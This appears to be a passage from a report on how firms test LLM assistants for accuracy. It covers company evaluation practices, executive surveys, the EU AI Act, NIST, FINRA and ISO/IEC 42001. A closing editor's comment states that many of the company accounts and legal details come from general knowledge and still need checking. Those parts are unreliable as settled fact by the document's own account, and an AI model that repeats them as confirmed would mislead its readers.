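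Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic. Their argument is persuasive for qualities on which readers can reasonably differ, such as the tone of a children's story, but much less so for a notice period, which has one correct length. A person who tries a few questions and forms an impression notices the writing first, so a vibe check is least useful for detecting a change that makes answers smoother and less accurate.

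A data scientist offered a more promising method, which starts with a list of what must not happen. The team turns each hazard into a requirement and links every test to at least one requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the product no longer meets. For example, a travel assistant might be required never to state a limit that isn't in the current policy. A failed test doesn't identify the cause, but the team can look for it by restoring the old model and the old document index one at a time.

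The same data scientist also said that when problems emerge late in development, teams tend to release the product anyway and promise to fix them later. Another participant said some teams launch without any evaluation. A firm can reduce the risk of releasing a product with known problems by agreeing, before the test, which result would stop the release.

### What named companies describe

Named companies' own accounts are more specific, but they mix descriptions of methods with advertising. Other firms can copy a method described as "linguists grade 500 conversations a day", but a claim such as "hallucinations fell by 90%" is hard to use without the question set, the definition of a hallucination and the starting rate.

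LinkedIn's evaluation process was close to what is needed to detect an assistant trading accuracy for fluency. *Musings on Building a Generative AI Product* (Bottaro and Ramgopal, 2024) reports that the company's linguists evaluated up to 500 conversations a day. They measured the hallucination rate separately from coherence and style, so better writing could not hide an increase in errors. The engineers also found that having the model reason step by step reduced hallucinations but made users wait longer while it produced text they never saw.

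GitHub described the large reference set for its programming assistant, Copilot, in *How we evaluate AI models and LLMs for GitHub Copilot* (2025). The company runs more than 4,000 automated tests, including daily runs on the models already in use. Daily runs are useful because a supplier can change a model or its settings even when the firm has changed nothing. For the chat feature, GitHub keeps over 1,000 technical questions. A second language model grades the more complex answers, and staff audit its grading. Programming is unusually easy to test, however, because software can run the code and check the result.

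*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (2024) describes an assistant that answers support questions from drivers for DoorDash, a delivery company. A check compares each answer with the retrieved help articles before the driver sees it. The first stage is a quick comparison of wording, and a language model then inspects only the suspicious answers. This saves time, but a wrong answer that closely resembles its source may never reach the second stage. For example, "You can claim within 30 days" differs by only one word from "You can't claim within 30 days."

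DoorDash also reported that the check cut hallucinations by 90% and severe compliance problems by 99%. The 90% figure could mean a fall from 10% of answers to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. A firm with 100,000 answers a month would still have 1,000 hallucinated answers in the first case and 100 in the second.

Klarna, a payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the first month. It offered indirect evidence of the assistant's quality, reporting that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, which it presented as a sign of greater accuracy. Repeat inquiries can also fall because customers believe a wrong answer or give up. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that giving too much weight to cost had lowered the quality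 of its service, and the company began recruiting people again. This is a rare public admission of trading quality for cost, but it doesn't establish that the assistant silently traded accuracy for fluency, because Klarna published no error rates from before and after.

Resources alone don't guarantee systematic checks. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. It found that manual testing took up 76.6% of the teams' effort, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Nearly half chose their measures ad hoc.

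None of the accounts from LinkedIn, GitHub, DoorDash and Klarna gives an abstention rate or compares stated confidence with results. Companies may well measure both in private, but a buyer can't tell from these accounts and should ask for the figures before accepting a claim that an assistant "knows when it doesn't know".

### What executives report

The wording of surveys that seem to offer the missing overview needs careful reading. The August 2026 survey in which 26% of executives reported AI errors reaching boards or outsiders also found that 84% trusted AI's accuracy. Workiva, which sells software for financial reporting and audit, sponsored the survey. Its press release, *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), also includes a call from its finance chief for platforms that connect AI to auditable data, which the company sells.

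The survey polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Three news reports added details or changed the meaning: Gaetano's article, FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, and Lagonsin's *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (2026).

| Account | What executives were confident about | What internal audits had found |
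|---|---|---|
| Workiva | AI output without human review | Errors that reached outsiders or the board |
| Gaetano | AI outputs in an annual report, without human review | Errors that reached outsiders or the board |
| FM magazine | AI outputs in annual reports, without human review | Errors that reached investors, other outsiders or boards |
| Lagonsin | AI-generated output without human review | Errors caught before they reached outsiders or the board |

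Lagonsin's version reverses the finding by presenting failures of review as successes. The sponsor's wording and the other two reports agree, so the errors did get past review. The question about confidence concerned annual reports, not AI answers in general, so it was also narrower than the headlines suggest. Gaetano breaks the 84% into 45% who were very confident and 39% who were only somewhat confident.

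The two figures are less contradictory than they look. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 10% were confident and also knew of an escaped error, because 84% and 26% add up to 110%. The other 16% who reported errors could all have lacked confidence. The true overlap is probably larger than 10%, but it can't be calculated from the published percentages.

A firm with one wrong figure in a thousand documents counts the same towards the 26% as a firm with hundreds. A firm that never audits its AI output has no findings to report, so it counts as having no errors. If more firms began proper audits, the percentage could rise even as errors became rarer.

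*AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) also reports that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether the policy works. When errors surface, internal auditors are often the ones who find them, after the output has reached a board, a regulator or the public. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports a survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI. That is a concern if the people who approve a faster or cheaper setting are also the least likely to question its answers.

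IBM commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives at large employers in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in September 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year. Of those, 40%, or about a third of all respondents, said their organisation had changed its AI policy or framework in response. An "AI-related incident" can be a data leak or a system failure as well as a wrong answer, so the survey can't show how common fluent errors are.

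Confidence in passing an audit is also a poor guide to whether an assistant's answers are accurate. Gaetano cites a report by the accounting firm Schellman in which 74% of AI governance professionals believed that their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today. Only 27% called their governance programme fully mature, and 65% reported an incident or near miss in the past two years. These answers can be compatible, because an organisation may pass an audit of its procedures while its assistant still gives wrong answers.

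### The accuracy duty in European law

The EU AI Act contains the most direct legal requirement on accuracy, but the requirement applies only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as selecting job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, or assessing creditworthiness. An assistant that answers questions about taxi fares is probably not high-risk, but it probably becomes so if the personnel department starts using it to rank applicants.

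Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The Act sets no maximum error rate. It applies to providers that supply the EU market wherever they are headquartered, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

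Under Article 26, a firm that only uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The firm doesn't have to calculate the system's error rate itself. A firm that builds an assistant for a high-risk purpose and puts it into service under its own name can be the provider, in which case it must declare the assistant's accuracy.

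Declaring accuracy may still not reveal a silent trade. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, Version B was right 84% of the time and Version A 76%, but B gave four times as many wrong answers. A provider could replace A with B and declare a higher accuracy. Unless regulators or standards also required the error and abstention rates, the declaration might not show that the assistant had become more dangerous to rely on.

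These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

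Unfinished standards are one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers know they will have to declare accuracy, but they have no harmonised standard for measuring it.

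The amendments left other parts of the Act in place. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, with a limited exception. These duties include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Such a notice may make some users more careful, but it would not reveal that an update had doubled the system's error rate.

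### American guidance and the ISO standard

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile in July 2024 to accompany its general AI risk management framework. The profile lists "confabulation" (confidently stated false content) as one of 12 risks. NIST suggests that organisations verify sources and citations before and after deployment, and warns against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. These suggestions are sensible and specific, but voluntary, and they set no limit on error rates.

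In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, that called for independent validation of the models banks use, including "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Applying this to an assistant would come close to measuring its error rate. But the guidance defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and an assistant that explains overdraft rules fits that definition poorly. A revision in April 2026 appears to have replaced the 2011 guidance and to exclude generative AI. If so, American banks have less specific guidance for a chat assistant than for a credit model.

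FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, reminded its members in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm must supervise its business, and its communications with the public must not be false or misleading, whether a person or an AI writes them. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA suggests practices such as keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs regularly for errors. A firm that follows these suggestions will have most of the records it needs to compare two versions of a model. FINRA doesn't prescribe how many answers to check or how many may be wrong.

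ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, requires firms that adopt it to set up a management system for AI. They must assign responsibilities, assess risks, decide what to monitor and how, and carry out internal audits. An independent body can then certify the firm. Because the firm chooses its own measures, it can hold a certificate while tracking only response times and user satisfaction. The certificate shows that the firm has a system for managing AI, but not how often its assistant is wrong, so customers who want to know that still have to ask.

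| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it require a measured error rate? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems | No, but providers must declare accuracy figures | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST generative AI profile | No | No, it suggests tests | Voluntary |
| American bank guidance | Supervisory guidance, not law | The 2011 text called for comparing outputs with outcomes | Revision appears to leave out generative AI |
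| FINRA rules | Yes, for member firms | No, they require supervision and fair communications | Existing rules cover AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if a contract or customer demands it | No, the firm chooses what to measure | Certification available |

A firm can meet every process requirement in this table and still be liable for a wrong answer. For instance, the tribunal that ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt looked at what the chatbot had told him and whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Records of regular error checks could help a firm show such care, but they could also show that it knew errors were rising and did nothing.

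### Audits of the companies that build the models

Separate rules apply to the companies that develop the underlying models. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models in the EU have had duties covering matters such as technical documentation and, for the most capable models, the assessment of large-scale risks. The European Commission points these providers to a code of practice instead of harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the code doesn't carry the same presumption of compliance as those standards.

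Some laws and voluntary commitments call for audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, for a similar purpose. An auditor may examine whether a developer follows its own safety framework, tests for dangerous capabilities and reports serious incidents. These checks are important, but they provide little evidence of whether a particular firm's assistant gives the right sick-pay deadline. That also depends on the firm's documents, search, instructions and settings, and the developer's auditor doesn't see any of these.

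A supplier's audit report can't replace a firm's own tests, and a firm that wants better information has to negotiate for it. Three contract terms would help most in detecting when an assistant trades accuracy for fluency. They would require the supplier to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, to give notice before changing the model or its default settings, and to keep the old version available long enough for the firm to run its reference set on both.

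<!-- Note for the editor: the supplied pages did not cover several items the remit asks for. The following come from general knowledge and need a check before publication: the accounts from LinkedIn, GitHub, DoorDash and Klarna (including the statement that none gives an abstention rate or calibration check); the content of Articles 15 and 26 and the list of high-risk purposes in the EU AI Act; the duties of general-purpose model providers; the NIST profile; SR 11-7; FINRA's 2024 notice and 2026 oversight report; ISO/IEC 42001; and the tribunal's reasoning on reasonable care in Moffatt. The least certain item is the April 2026 revision of the bank guidance and its exclusion of generative AI, which the text therefore hedges. The late-2026 status of the NIST profile, the FINRA material and ISO/IEC 42001 is also unconfirmed. Klokner, Peck, Nordqvist, Lagonsin, Steptoe and Osborne Clarke were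 available only as short excerpts. -->
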